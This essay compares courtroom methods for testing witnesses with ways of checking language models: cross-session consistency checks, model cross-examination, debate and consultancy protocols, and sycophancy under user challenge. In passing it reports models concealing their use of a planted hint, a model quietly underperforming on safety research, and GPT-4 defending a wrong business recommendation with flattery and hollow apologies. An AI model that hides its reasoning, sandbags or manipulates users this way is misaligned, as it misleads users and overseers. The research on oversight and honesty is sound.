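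Unlike a human witness, a language model doesn't tire, and its earlier answers stay available to it as text unless the conversation gets very long. If it makes a mistake early on, it can keep adding details that fit the mistake. A long, consistent conversation with a model is therefore less reassuring than five hours of consistent testimony from a person.

Courts also keep witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify, so that they can't match their stories. Users can do this with a single model by opening a new session. The new copy has the same training, but it can't see what the first copy wrote.

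The check works because a model gives each possible next piece of text a probability and then picks one, partly at random. If training has firmly linked a question to one answer, nearly all the probability goes to that answer and every copy gives it. If not, the probability is spread over many plausible answers, and the copies tend to disagree. Disagreement is therefore a sign that the model is guessing, rather than struggling to keep up a lie.

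### A suspect citation

Suppose a model's advice on heating cites an article called "Heat Pumps in Older Terraced Houses" and names two authors. The user opens five new sessions, with web search and memory switched off, and asks in each one who wrote the article, without mentioning the two names. A trial lawyer would use the names in a leading question, but models tend to agree with their users, so five yes answers would prove very little.

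If the model made the article up, there are no real author names for it to reproduce. If its most likely pair of names comes up 30% of the time, the chance that all five copies give that pair is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. For a real article that the model has learned well, the right names might come up 98% of the time, so all five copies would agree about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

A model can also learn the wrong names in training, perhaps because many web pages repeat the same error. If each copy gives the wrong names 95% of the time, all five will agree on them about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

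Suppose that of 100 citations, 80 are correct, 12 were made up by the model on the spot, and 8 are errors it learned in training. About 72 of the correct citations will pass the check, along with 6 of the learned errors and almost none of the made-up ones. Wrong citations drop from 20% of the original set to about 8% of those that pass, but 8 correct citations fail. In the terms used for jurors, this is sensitivity, since the check rejects a much larger share of the wrong citations than of the correct ones. Opening five more sessions would catch only one or two of the 6 remaining errors, and about 7 more correct citations would fail.

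A reader can check whether a cited work exists in a minute by searching a library catalogue. Comparing answers from several copies of the model is more useful for claims that are hard to look up.

### How well do these checks work?

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model cross-examine another. The examiner receives a claim, writes questions about it, follows up on the answers for up to five rounds, and then decides whether the claim is correct. In one example, the claim is that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The examiner asks who the god of marriage is, and the other model contradicts the claim by answering Hymenaeus.

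The researchers compared this with just asking "Are you sure?" They reported how many false claims each method rejected and how many of its rejections were right. Those figures and the model's overall accuracy also give the share of true claims that each method wrongly rejected. The table shows the results for GPT-3, in both roles, on a set of trivia questions.

| Method | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Gap |
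|---|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| One cross-examination | 65% | 5% | 60 points |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 72% | 5% | 67 points |

Few of the experiments on jurors produced a result like this. The check worked less well on questions where GPT-3 was wrong about half the time. On those questions, the majority vote rejected about 20% of the true claims.

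Follow-up questions made a real difference. Without them, the share of false claims that the majority vote caught fell from 72% to 65%.

The model under examination answered questions in one continuing conversation, so it could see its earlier answers and build on them. That may be how some errors got through. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the transcripts and found that when the examiner accepted a false claim, the model under examination had usually answered the questions wrongly too. One false claim was that an octahedron has eight corners. The model repeated this under questioning and added that three edges meet at each corner. These answers were consistent with each other because both are true of a cube, but an octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each.

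These were trivia questions put to models from 2022 and 2023. Newer models get most such questions right, and their remaining errors may be more persistent.

A later method compares answers from different models. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, rephrased each question several ways and put the versions to several models. Another model then checked every sentence of the original answer for contradictions with the new answers. On 847 questions whose answers people had already checked, 84% of the answers the method flagged were flawed, but it missed nearly half of the flawed ones.

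When the researchers took all the new answers from one model, 77% of the flagged answers were flawed, and the method caught 52% of errors, compared with 53% when they used different models. Using different models therefore mainly reduced false alarms. Three new answers worked about as well as twenty.

### Why copies agree on a mistake

In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of research on false statements by models, Alansari and Luqman (2025) conclude that consistency checks do not reliably catch subtle factual errors. Copies of a model share the same training, so they will all repeat anything false they learned from it. Keeping witnesses in separate rooms has the same limit if they have already read the same inaccurate newspaper report.

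Training can teach a model to repeat its own mistakes. Developers often have a model write out its reasoning and then reward it if the final answer is right. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, point out that the reward also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning. In their illustration, a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, drops the idea, and still reaches the correct answer. The reward then makes the sentence about Arizona slightly more likely in future.

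They trained six models this way and used multiple-choice questions to measure how often each model picked a false statement before and after being rewarded for it. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with only 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training. The increase was just as large for statements the model had retracted, and it was largest on the hardest questions. The models also became less likely to decline to answer questions about their own rewarded errors.

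Atmakuru and Goyal don't report how this affects consistency checks, and an increase of five percentage points alone would barely change the citation check. If the most likely pair of invented names came up 35% of the time instead of 30%, all five copies would still agree on it only about 0.5% of the time. But false statements appeared in a quarter to a half of the sentences in these models' reasoning, and developers may train a model on similar questions many times. That training could turn an error that begins as a guess into one that every copy repeats. The evidence for this is thin, because choosing a false statement from a list isn't the same as writing it unprompted.

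### What a model leaves out

Comparing copies can't reveal something they all leave out, because there is no statement to contradict. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a planted hint. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the test they acknowledged using the hint in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead. For example, a model asked which of four things raises the risk of cancer, with a hint pointing to fish, might write a long argument that fish does.

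In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. This is hard to detect by asking about the work, because half-finished research looks much the same whether the task was too hard or the model did less than it could. To tell the difference, someone would have to know how well the model does on similar tasks.

OpenAI has also trained models to follow an answer with a confession, a separate report on whether they followed their instructions and where they took shortcuts. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the score for the answer. Prosecutors do something similar when they offer a witness immunity, which removes the main reason to keep quiet.

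This is more promising than a threat, but the trainers still need to know which confessions are true, as a court needs to know which witnesses lied. They can tell on tasks they designed to produce a particular fault. It is harder to tell whether a model will report a fault as accurately when nobody knows to look for it.

A confession also can't reveal a mistake that nothing in the model flags. If a model has firmly learned the wrong authors for an article, it breaks no instruction and takes no shortcut when it names them, so an honest confession will report no problem.

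## What happens when a person challenges a model's answer?

Most people check an answer by objecting to it in the same conversation rather than by opening five new sessions. They say that a figure looks too high, or just ask whether the model is sure. The model then keeps its answer or changes it, and the user has to work out what that means.

Researchers have found that a challenged model may defend its answer or change it, and either reaction can mislead the person asking. GPT-4 defended a poor business recommendation when consultants questioned it, while other models have dropped correct answers because someone expressed doubt.

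### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

The most direct evidence from professionals comes from *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) questioned GPT-4's analysis of a business case. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's three clothing brands deserved investment, and were given a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders.

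The data came from a larger experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Its designers wanted a case that GPT-4 would probably get wrong if someone simply pasted in the material. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and studied how 72 consultants tried to check the model's work, according to Walsh's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants challenged the model by fact-checking, exposing flaws and pushing back, the three kinds of challenge listed in Ferrazzi and Smith's *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*. A consultant might ask where a growth figure came from, point out that it conflicted with the spreadsheet, or argue for another brand.

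The researchers then classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies as appeals to credibility, logic or emotion. They found that after an initial challenge, GPT-4 produced more statistics and other information to support its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances about its effort, but kept the same conclusion. It used a wider mix of tactics in response to further questions. Randazzo and colleagues call this escalation "persuasion bombing".

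Some of GPT-4's replies sounded like concessions. One consultant received the reply, "You are correct in your assessment." There were also apologies for errors that GPT-4's output described as minor, and one reply blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data. A consultant who took the apology as a sign that the answer had been revised could easily miss that the recommendation was the same.

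The classification treats a visible calculation as an appeal to credibility and a comparison of figures as an appeal to logic, but an honest analyst with the right answer would offer both when questioned. Counting such tactics therefore shows how GPT-4 responded to a challenge, but not whether the response was good.

### Why some accounts give 244 participants

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, gives the number of consultants as 244 instead of 72. That is the number of consultants on the clothing case who received GPT-4 in the larger experiment, including 125 who also received brief training in writing prompts. The 72 seem to be the members of this group who challenged the model's output, since Walsh describes them as consultants who attempted to validate it.

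The number of prompts fits this reading. Consultants with GPT-4 spent an average of about 28 minutes on the case. If 72 people had written all 4,339 prompts, they would have averaged about 60 each, or one every half-minute, which leaves little time to read the replies. With 244 people, the average is about 18.

If this is right, about 70% of the consultants who had GPT-4 never challenged it. Those who did may not have done so often. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training on checking AI output, puts the number of attempts at 132, or fewer than two for each of them. The evidence for the later stages of the escalation would then come from the few consultants who kept going.

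### Did the consultants give in?

On this case, 84.5% of consultants who worked without GPT-4 recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had only GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the training. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the memos written with GPT-4 clearer and more persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong.

These results don't show what effect the challenges had, because *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* doesn't separate consultants who challenged GPT-4 from those who accepted its first answer. Questioning the model might have helped some consultants avoid mistakes but led others to make them. Walsh quotes Randazzo as saying that people end up persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, but gives no figure for how many did.

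A companion paper on the same 244 consultants bears a little more directly on this question. It groups them by how they worked with GPT-4, as Walsh explains in *3 ways to use AI*. About 60% worked through the whole case in conversation with the model, sometimes accepting its advice and sometimes challenging it. Another 14% did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 only for specific help, such as the formula for a growth rate. This group made the most accurate recommendations.

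Fortune (2026) adds that some consultants in the conversational group asked GPT-4 to check its own work, and its confident defence of a wrong answer convinced them. These cases show that asking a model to check itself can mislead users, but not how often it does. The consultants also chose their own way of working, so those who did their own analysis may already have been better analysts.

### Was GPT-4 wrong to defend its answer?

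Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023, that the case may not have had a correct answer, and that people normally defend a position when someone questions it.

The consultants in the study used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, and developers have changed how they train models several times since. This seriously limits what the study can show about how often current models respond to doubt with more persuasion, though it is still good evidence that a model can do so.

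Downes is less convincing about the correct answer. The experiment's designers say the case had an "objectively correct recommendation", BCG consultants graded the memos against it, and more than four in five unaided consultants found it. Still, the answer is correct only in the way an exam answer is. The people who wrote the case planted clues that pointed to one brand, and there is no real company whose later sales could prove them wrong.

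His point about defending a position matters most, because a user who wrongly challenges a correct answer needs the model to keep its answer and explain why. Randazzo and colleagues studied a single case, chosen because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so they couldn't compare how it defended right and wrong answers. Like a jury experiment that uses only flawed testimony, their study can't show whether the model's persistence is a sign that its answer is right.

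### Correct answers that don't survive doubt

Other researchers have made this comparison with short factual questions, and many of the models they tested abandoned their answers too easily when challenged. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked trivia questions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, two models far smaller than those behind popular chatbots. They replied to each answer, right or wrong, with one of the same four scripted objections. In one, the user only expressed doubt and asked, "Are you sure?" In the others, the user claimed to be an expert, said the answer had upset them, or said that everyone they had asked disagreed.

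| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers replaced with wrong ones | 41.8% | 43.1% |
| Right answers withdrawn without a clear replacement | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| Accuracy before the objection | 82% | 83% |
| Accuracy after the objection | 49% | 43% |

The last two rows follow from the counts that Aamir and Bin Adil report. The fall in accuracy looks especially steep because they deliberately chose questions that the models mostly got right, which left many correct answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. But at these rates, an objection would raise overall accuracy only for a model that was initially right less than about 22% of the time, which is too seldom for anyone to want its advice.

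The figures for wrong answers are rough because they come from only 34 questions per model. Another model graded the answers. The researchers checked its unclear verdicts by hand but didn't compare all its grades with a person's.

Scoring these transcripts required a grader that could follow the meaning of a reply. A simpler method only checks whether the correct answer appears in the reply, so it counts "it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct when the answer is Mars. Here, that method would have put the rate at which models gave way 18 to 24 percentage points too low. Studies that rely on it may make models look firmer than they are.

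Larger models do better in some respects. Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes University of Arizona research on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers repeated false statements during a conversation, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to eventually affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second chance.

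Whether a perfect record of corrections is better than 13% depends on what the models were asked. If the question is whether a statement is true, a model that reverses its answer whenever someone challenges it will correct every error, but it will also make every right answer wrong. Kelley doesn't report how often the same second chance changed correct answers, so the result can't show whether the models recognised their mistakes.

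Some models in the Arizona research repeatedly reversed themselves, accepting a false statement, rejecting it and then accepting it again. Marvin Slepian, the cardiologist who led the work, points out that a decision based on such a conversation would depend on chance. The user is left with the model's last answer and has no reason to prefer it to the one before.

### Why some answers hold and others give way

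Part of the difference may come from the kind of answer. A trivia answer is a word or two, so a model can change it without contradicting much else. GPT-4 gave the consultants a recommendation with an analysis, which stayed in the conversation. Each new reply had to fit what GPT-4 had already written, and the easiest way to do that was to restate the analysis. This would explain why GPT-4 agreed with the consultants in tone but kept its conclusion, though nobody has tested the explanation on the consulting case.

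A model's knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. All seven models in the Arizona research were easier to mislead on obscure topics. If a model's original answer was close to a guess, a sentence of doubt may be enough to change it.

Training can also make models too agreeable. Ferrazzi and Smith cite Anthropic research that found the human ratings used in training can reward agreement with the user. Walsh quotes Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers on the consulting study, who blames the opposite behaviour on design, saying systems like GPT-4 are built for "adoption and stickiness". Both explanations are plausible because an answer can please people by agreeing with them or by sounding authoritative, which also makes it hard to predict which a particular model will do.

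The wording of the objection also matters, but its effect varies by model. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Qwen replaced 49.7% of its right answers when the user expressed plain doubt and 37.7% when the user claimed to be upset. Llama showed the opposite pattern, replacing 37.8% after doubt and 52.4% after the user claimed to be upset. Claiming to be an expert was among the least effective objections for both. A user therefore can't assume that wording shown to be safe in tests on one model will be safe with another.

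None of the four objections gave the model a fact about the question. The claim to expertise came closest, since a real expert's disagreement is evidence, but a model can't verify that the user is an expert. Ideally, a model would change its answer when an objection contains a good reason and keep it otherwise. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests for both by trying to talk models out of wrong answers as well as right ones. If a test challenged only right answers, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

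A model can resist bad objections and still accept good ones. Aamir and Bin Adil describe work by Kelkar and colleagues, who altered models' activations to make the models more doubtful and more inclined to scrutinise claims. This reduced sycophancy without making the models less accurate when the user was right.

It is harder to tell from a model's activations that it is about to give way. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a simple pattern that would predict this just before the second answer. An early test on a few questions scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But on questions they hadn't used to find the pattern, the best scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. A more complicated pattern may exist, but they found nothing that a developer could use as a warning.

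### Children in the witness box

Human witnesses can also back down too easily when challenged. In 2003 the psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne published an experiment in which they questioned five- and six-year-olds about a visit to a police station and later cross-examined them on their answers. The children changed correct answers as well as wrong ones.

A young child may retract a true statement because an adult keeps suggesting that it is false. The retraction is then better evidence of the child's willingness to contradict an adult than of what happened at the police station, but a jury watching it may conclude that the lawyer has exposed a mistake.

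Sycophantic models pose the same problem for their users, but it is harder to notice. Jurors know that a frightened six-year-old might be trying to please the lawyer, whereas a model usually introduces its new answer with a fluent apology and a reason, so it can seem to have found a real error.

### What a changed answer proves

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user challenges every answer in the same way, and the model drops 30% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The challenge seems to work quite well, since the model is twice as likely to drop a wrong answer as a right one.

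| After the challenge | Answers that had been right | Answers that had been wrong | Share that had been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 24 | 12 | 67% |
| Kept | 56 | 8 | 87.5% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Two-thirds of the answers the model drops were right. The model is less likely to drop a right answer than a wrong one, but it starts with four times as many right answers, so they make up most of what it drops. The answers it keeps are somewhat more reliable, with 87.5% right compared with 80% before the challenge.

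A user who accepted every change would end up with fewer right answers. The model kept 56 right answers, and even if it replaced all 12 of the wrong answers it dropped with right ones, the total would be 68, or 12 fewer than before the challenge. The challenge does give the user some information, but it helps only if the user checks the dropped answers elsewhere instead of accepting the model's replacements.

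More generally, let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the model drops, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it drops. The chance that a dropped answer had been right is

*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

This falls below one-half only if *b*/*a* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). A model that is right 80% of the time must be more than four times as likely to retract a wrong answer as a right one, and a model that is right 95% of the time must be more than 19 times as likely. A retraction from a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, unless the model almost never retracts right answers.

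The two small models fall well short of this standard. Aamir and Bin Adil report how often wrong answers became right, but not how often the models swapped one wrong answer for another, so *b* is unknown. Qwen dropped 275 right answers. Even if *b* were 100%, meaning Qwen also dropped all 136 of its wrong answers, 67% of the answers it dropped would have been right ones. For Llama the figure is at least 71%.

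GPT-3 did much better in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where asking "Are you sure?" led it to reject 20% of its false claims and only 2% of its true ones. If 80% of its first answers had been right, only 29% of the claims it rejected would have been true, so a retraction would have been a good reason to suspect an error. But GPT-3 also kept four-fifths of its false claims when challenged, so users who trusted the answers it kept would have been falsely reassured far too often.

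All these calculations assume that the user challenges every answer. In practice, people object when something looks wrong, and a user who knows a little about the subject will challenge wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose the user challenges 20% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The user then challenges 16 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so only 57% of the challenged answers were originally right. If the model drops answers at the same rates as before, 40% of the answers it drops were right, instead of 67%.

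Of all the answers, 80% were right, compared with 57% of those the user doubted and 40% of those the model then retracted. The user's doubt was therefore more useful than the model's retraction for identifying wrong answers. Someone who knows nothing about the subject and challenges answers at random gets only the smaller benefit of the retraction.

### Challenges that contain evidence

A challenge can also give the model new information. Suppose a model says that a garden shed may be three metres high. Asking "Are you sure?" gives it no evidence about whether that is right. The owner could instead paste in the council's rules and ask whether the answer fits them. The model would then have a good reason to change its answer if the limit is 2.5 metres, or to keep it if the rules allow three.

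Useful evidence should therefore make the model drop more wrong answers and fewer right ones, while false evidence could do the reverse. The invented rates below illustrate how much could change for a model that gets 80% of its first answers right.

| What the challenge contains | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers dropped | Dropped answers that had been right | Kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
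| Plain doubt | 30% | 60% | 67% | 87.5% |
| Accurate, relevant evidence | 5% | 80% | 20% | 95% |
| Convincing but false evidence | 60% | 70% | 77% | 84% |

When the user challenges the model with accurate evidence, the user can reasonably accept the changes. The model keeps 76 right answers and drops 16 wrong ones, so it needs to correct only five of those to exceed the original 80. When the user expresses doubt without evidence, accepting the changes would lower accuracy even if the model corrected every wrong answer it dropped.

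The owner might supply false evidence by mistake, such as an old version of the rules or forum advice about a different country. A model that follows whatever the user supplies would then give up a correct answer for a bad reason, and could cite the document to justify it. Before pasting anything in, the owner has to know that it is current and applies to the garden.

By then the owner may hardly need the model, since anyone can compare three metres with 2.5. Evidence helps more when the user has a relevant fact but can't work out what follows from it. The consultants were in that position. Their interview notes contained the clues that should have changed GPT-4's recommendation, and a consultant could have quoted a passage and asked how the recommendation fitted it. Walsh doesn't report whether such challenges changed GPT-4's answer more often than general doubts did.

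## Does a second expert or a second AI help?

A challenge works better when it rests on evidence rather than doubt alone, but people who don't know the subject may have no evidence. They can ask a second adviser to look for some. In court, that adviser is usually an opposing expert, who can spot a flaw that most lawyers would miss and explain it to the jury directly.

AI safety researchers have proposed a similar arrangement, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a less able judge chooses between them. In both settings, someone who can't tell whether one adviser is right may be no better at choosing between two.

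### When experts contradict each other

In an experiment that Lora Levett and Kovera published in 2008, mock jurors read the transcript of a criminal trial in which the defence called an expert. The researchers varied the prosecution's reply and the quality of the defence expert's research. Jurors read either no opposing testimony, testimony from a standard opposing expert, or testimony from an opposing expert who discussed the methods behind the defence expert's research.

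Hearing the methods criticised did not help jurors tell flawed research from sound research. Jurors convicted more often whenever the prosecution had its own expert, whether or not that expert discussed methods and whether the defence expert's research was good or bad. Kovera explains in her article for the Association for Psychological Science that opposing experts made jurors question whether other scientists accepted the research, and jurors ended up doubting both experts.

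In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) reports three more studies with different cases, including a sexual harassment suit and a murder trial. Jurors again became sceptical of all the expert testimony. She also tried to improve the safeguard by correcting for the influence of jurors' attitudes and the experts' credentials, but the results were inconclusive.

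Expert testimony about the reliability of eyewitnesses has had a similar effect. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a review of 12 studies from before 1995, 10 of which found that this testimony made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses. Eight of the 12 could also show whether jurors had become better at telling good eyewitness evidence from bad, and only two of those eight found that they had.

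A side with enough money can usually find an expert to dispute almost anything. If opposing experts dispute sound research as often as flawed research, their disagreement is no evidence of a flaw. Still, the jurors' reaction is understandable, because treating the question as unsettled seems safest when two qualified people disagree and a juror can't follow their reasons.

Kovera describes one exception, an experiment she published with Jones in 2015. The opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the study and how those flaws invalidated the first expert's conclusions. This made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research, perhaps because they could follow the criticism themselves instead of taking the opposing expert's word for it.

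Deliberation may help too. Levett and Kovera's jurors took part online, presumably alone, whereas the juries in the colon cancer experiment discussed the case. Salerno and colleagues think questions about the weak expert's study worked partly by making the juries' discussions more productive.

### Disputing a fingerprint

Opposing experts have had more success against forensic evidence, at least for the side that calls them. In *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence*, Eastwood and Caldwell (2015) gave 155 mock jurors a sexual assault trial in which the prosecution's expert overstated what a hair comparison could prove. More jurors voted not guilty when a defence expert explained the limits of the comparison, but instructions from the judge had no effect on verdicts.

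In a study of 1,716 participants, Mitchell and Garrett's *Battling to a draw* (2021) compared three kinds of defence expert in a robbery case. One explained that fingerprint comparison is subjective and can go wrong. Another had examined the crime-scene print and found it too poor to compare. The third had compared it with the defendant's prints and concluded that the defendant couldn't have left it. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025) gives the results.

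| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert on the method's weaknesses | 58% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert who found the print unusable | 38% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert who excluded the defendant | 32% |

The prosecution's fingerprint expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points compared with no fingerprint evidence, and a defence expert who excluded the defendant removed 44 of those points. That is a good result if the prosecution's expert was wrong, but if that expert was right, the jury has lost its best evidence.

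Neither experiment can show whether jurors became more accurate, because neither included a sound version of the prosecution's evidence for comparison. In a real case, a second examination of the print would be useful evidence if the examiner were independent. But the defence could ask five examiners and call only the one who disagreed with the prosecution.

Jurors' fears also affected their estimates. When the defence expert found the print unusable, jurors who worried most about freeing guilty people put the chance that the defendant was the robber at 69% on average, compared with about 55% for everyone else. This difference mostly disappeared when the expert instead ruled out the defendant as the source of the print.

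### Experts who testify together

Some courts have the experts testify at the same time to try to learn more from their disagreements. This practice, called concurrent evidence or hot-tubbing, began in Australia. According to the New Law Journal, the experts first write their own reports, then a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then appear together before the judge, who chairs the discussion. The barristers can question them about the disagreements, and the experts can question each other.

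Having a second expert present should make it harder for an expert to bluff, because someone who understands the subject can object immediately. It might also encourage experts to act less like members of a team.

Having opposing experts testify concurrently may not make them less partisan. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and advanced doctoral students evaluate whether a defendant in a simulated case was criminally responsible. They sorted participants by whether their attitudes favoured the prosecution or the defence, then randomly assigned them to testify in the traditional way, concurrently or as the court's own expert. Prosecution experts rated the defendant as more responsible than defence experts did, by a very large margin of 1.87 standard deviations. Concurrent testimony did not shrink this gap, even though those experts had written a joint report. Only 48 of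 the original 93 participants testified, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018) showed an insanity case to 150 people called for jury service, with either traditional or concurrent expert testimony (*Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*). Concurrent testimony didn't improve their understanding or change their verdicts, but it made the experts who favoured the defence more credible. Jurors' existing attitudes to the insanity defence had more influence than the format.

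These experiments measured the experts' bias and the jurors' comprehension, opinions and verdicts, but not whether concurrent evidence helps anyone tell a sound opinion from a flawed one. Judges, the usual audience for concurrent evidence, might benefit more than jurors because they can ask their own questions and have time to study the joint statement.

### How AI debate and consultancy work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Debate draws on interactive proofs, a method from computer science for checking the claims of a more powerful machine. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version of debate.

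The judge first chooses which of two statements, one true and one false, seems right. The researchers assign each statement to a separate copy of the same model, and neither copy may concede. Both copies write an opening argument of at most 100 words at the same time, then read each other's arguments and reply. After a third round, the judge chooses again.

A consultancy uses only one copy. The researchers assign it a statement, which is false half the time, and it tries to persuade the judge over three rounds that the statement is true. The judge can ask questions throughout. This is close to cross-examining an expert when no opposing expert is available.

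Debate rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A debater defending the false statement has to invent support for it. The opponent knows enough to point this out, whereas in a consultancy only the judge can object.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested part of this premise on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They first established which side each of four models consistently took. The models were more persuasive when they argued for that side than against it, which supports the premise. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those for the opposite side as better. A debater that could read its opponent's argument before writing its own also had a significant advantage. Having both write at once removes that advantage.

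### The importance of hidden information

The early experiments mostly used questions about long stories. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the story but hid it from the judge, and found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same kind of task and found that debates between strong models helped both people and weaker models. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

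A debater who has read a story can quote the sentence that proves the other side wrong, and in some of these experiments the judge could trust that the quotations were genuine. The judge therefore learned facts as well as hearing arguments. In the Horizon litigation, the sub-postmasters' expert helped in a similar way by finding Fujitsu's own fault reports.

Debate helped less when judges could see everything the debaters saw. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 on mathematics, coding, logic and other problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes from this history that some of debate's early success came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an argument.

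### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as 3D-printed organs and nuclear fusion. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and later decided they weren't viable.

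The analysis covers 507 people. The researchers recruited them online and told them not to look anything up. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debates and acted as the consultant.

The counts below follow from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report for the people who judged alone.

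| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 | 58, rising to 68 | 57, rising to 73 |

People in a consultancy changed their minds more often than people who read a debate, but they gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones. Debate readers were about three times as likely to drop a wrong answer as a right one, so they were sensitive to whether an answer was right. The consultancy also raised confidence the most, without improving accuracy.

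The debate group read recorded arguments and couldn't question the debaters. The consultancy group apparently asked the model their own questions, since the sessions ran on a chat platform and the judge took turns with the consultant. If so, reading an argument between two AIs helped people more than questioning one AI themselves.

That comparison is quite uncertain. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. After the exchange, the debate group was about 9 percentage points ahead, with a margin of error of about 15 points based on the counts. The debate group improved by about 19 points more than the consultancy group, with a margin of about 17.

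The debate group also had more mistakes to correct, because only 51% of its members held the true general belief at the start, compared with 60% of the consultancy group. This gap probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results. If the debate group had started with 51.3% right answers and changed its mind at the same rates, it would have finished at about 63%. But the researchers also paid the debate group more, an average of £16.93 an hour instead of £11.48, which may have made people more careful.

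Even after a debate, more than four in ten judges chose the false statement. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. Of these, 58.4% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

The consultant argues for the false statement half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it will be right 50% of the time. Participants did about that well. People who use a model normally don't make it defend a randomly chosen answer. If the model picks its own answer and is right 90% of the time, someone who always agrees with it will also be right 90% of the time.

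Elasky and colleagues argue that consultancy looked artificially weak in earlier research when the consultant had to defend an answer it wouldn't have given. The experiment by Carro and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than the debaters, chose the true statement about 85% of the time before it read any arguments. Someone who accepted its answer would usually have done much better than the people who read a debate.

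Debate still has a purpose, which is to help when a model may be mistaken or dishonest and nobody can safely take its word. The forced consultancy reasonably imitates a model that is trying to mislead, but it is a poor guide to what happens when people question a model that is usually right.

### Several judges

Carro and colleagues also combined the judgments of people who had read the same debate. They formed 72 groups of three after the experiment and counted each group's votes. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of groups. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised this to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. That is a difference of only two groups, which is weak evidence that the weighting helped.

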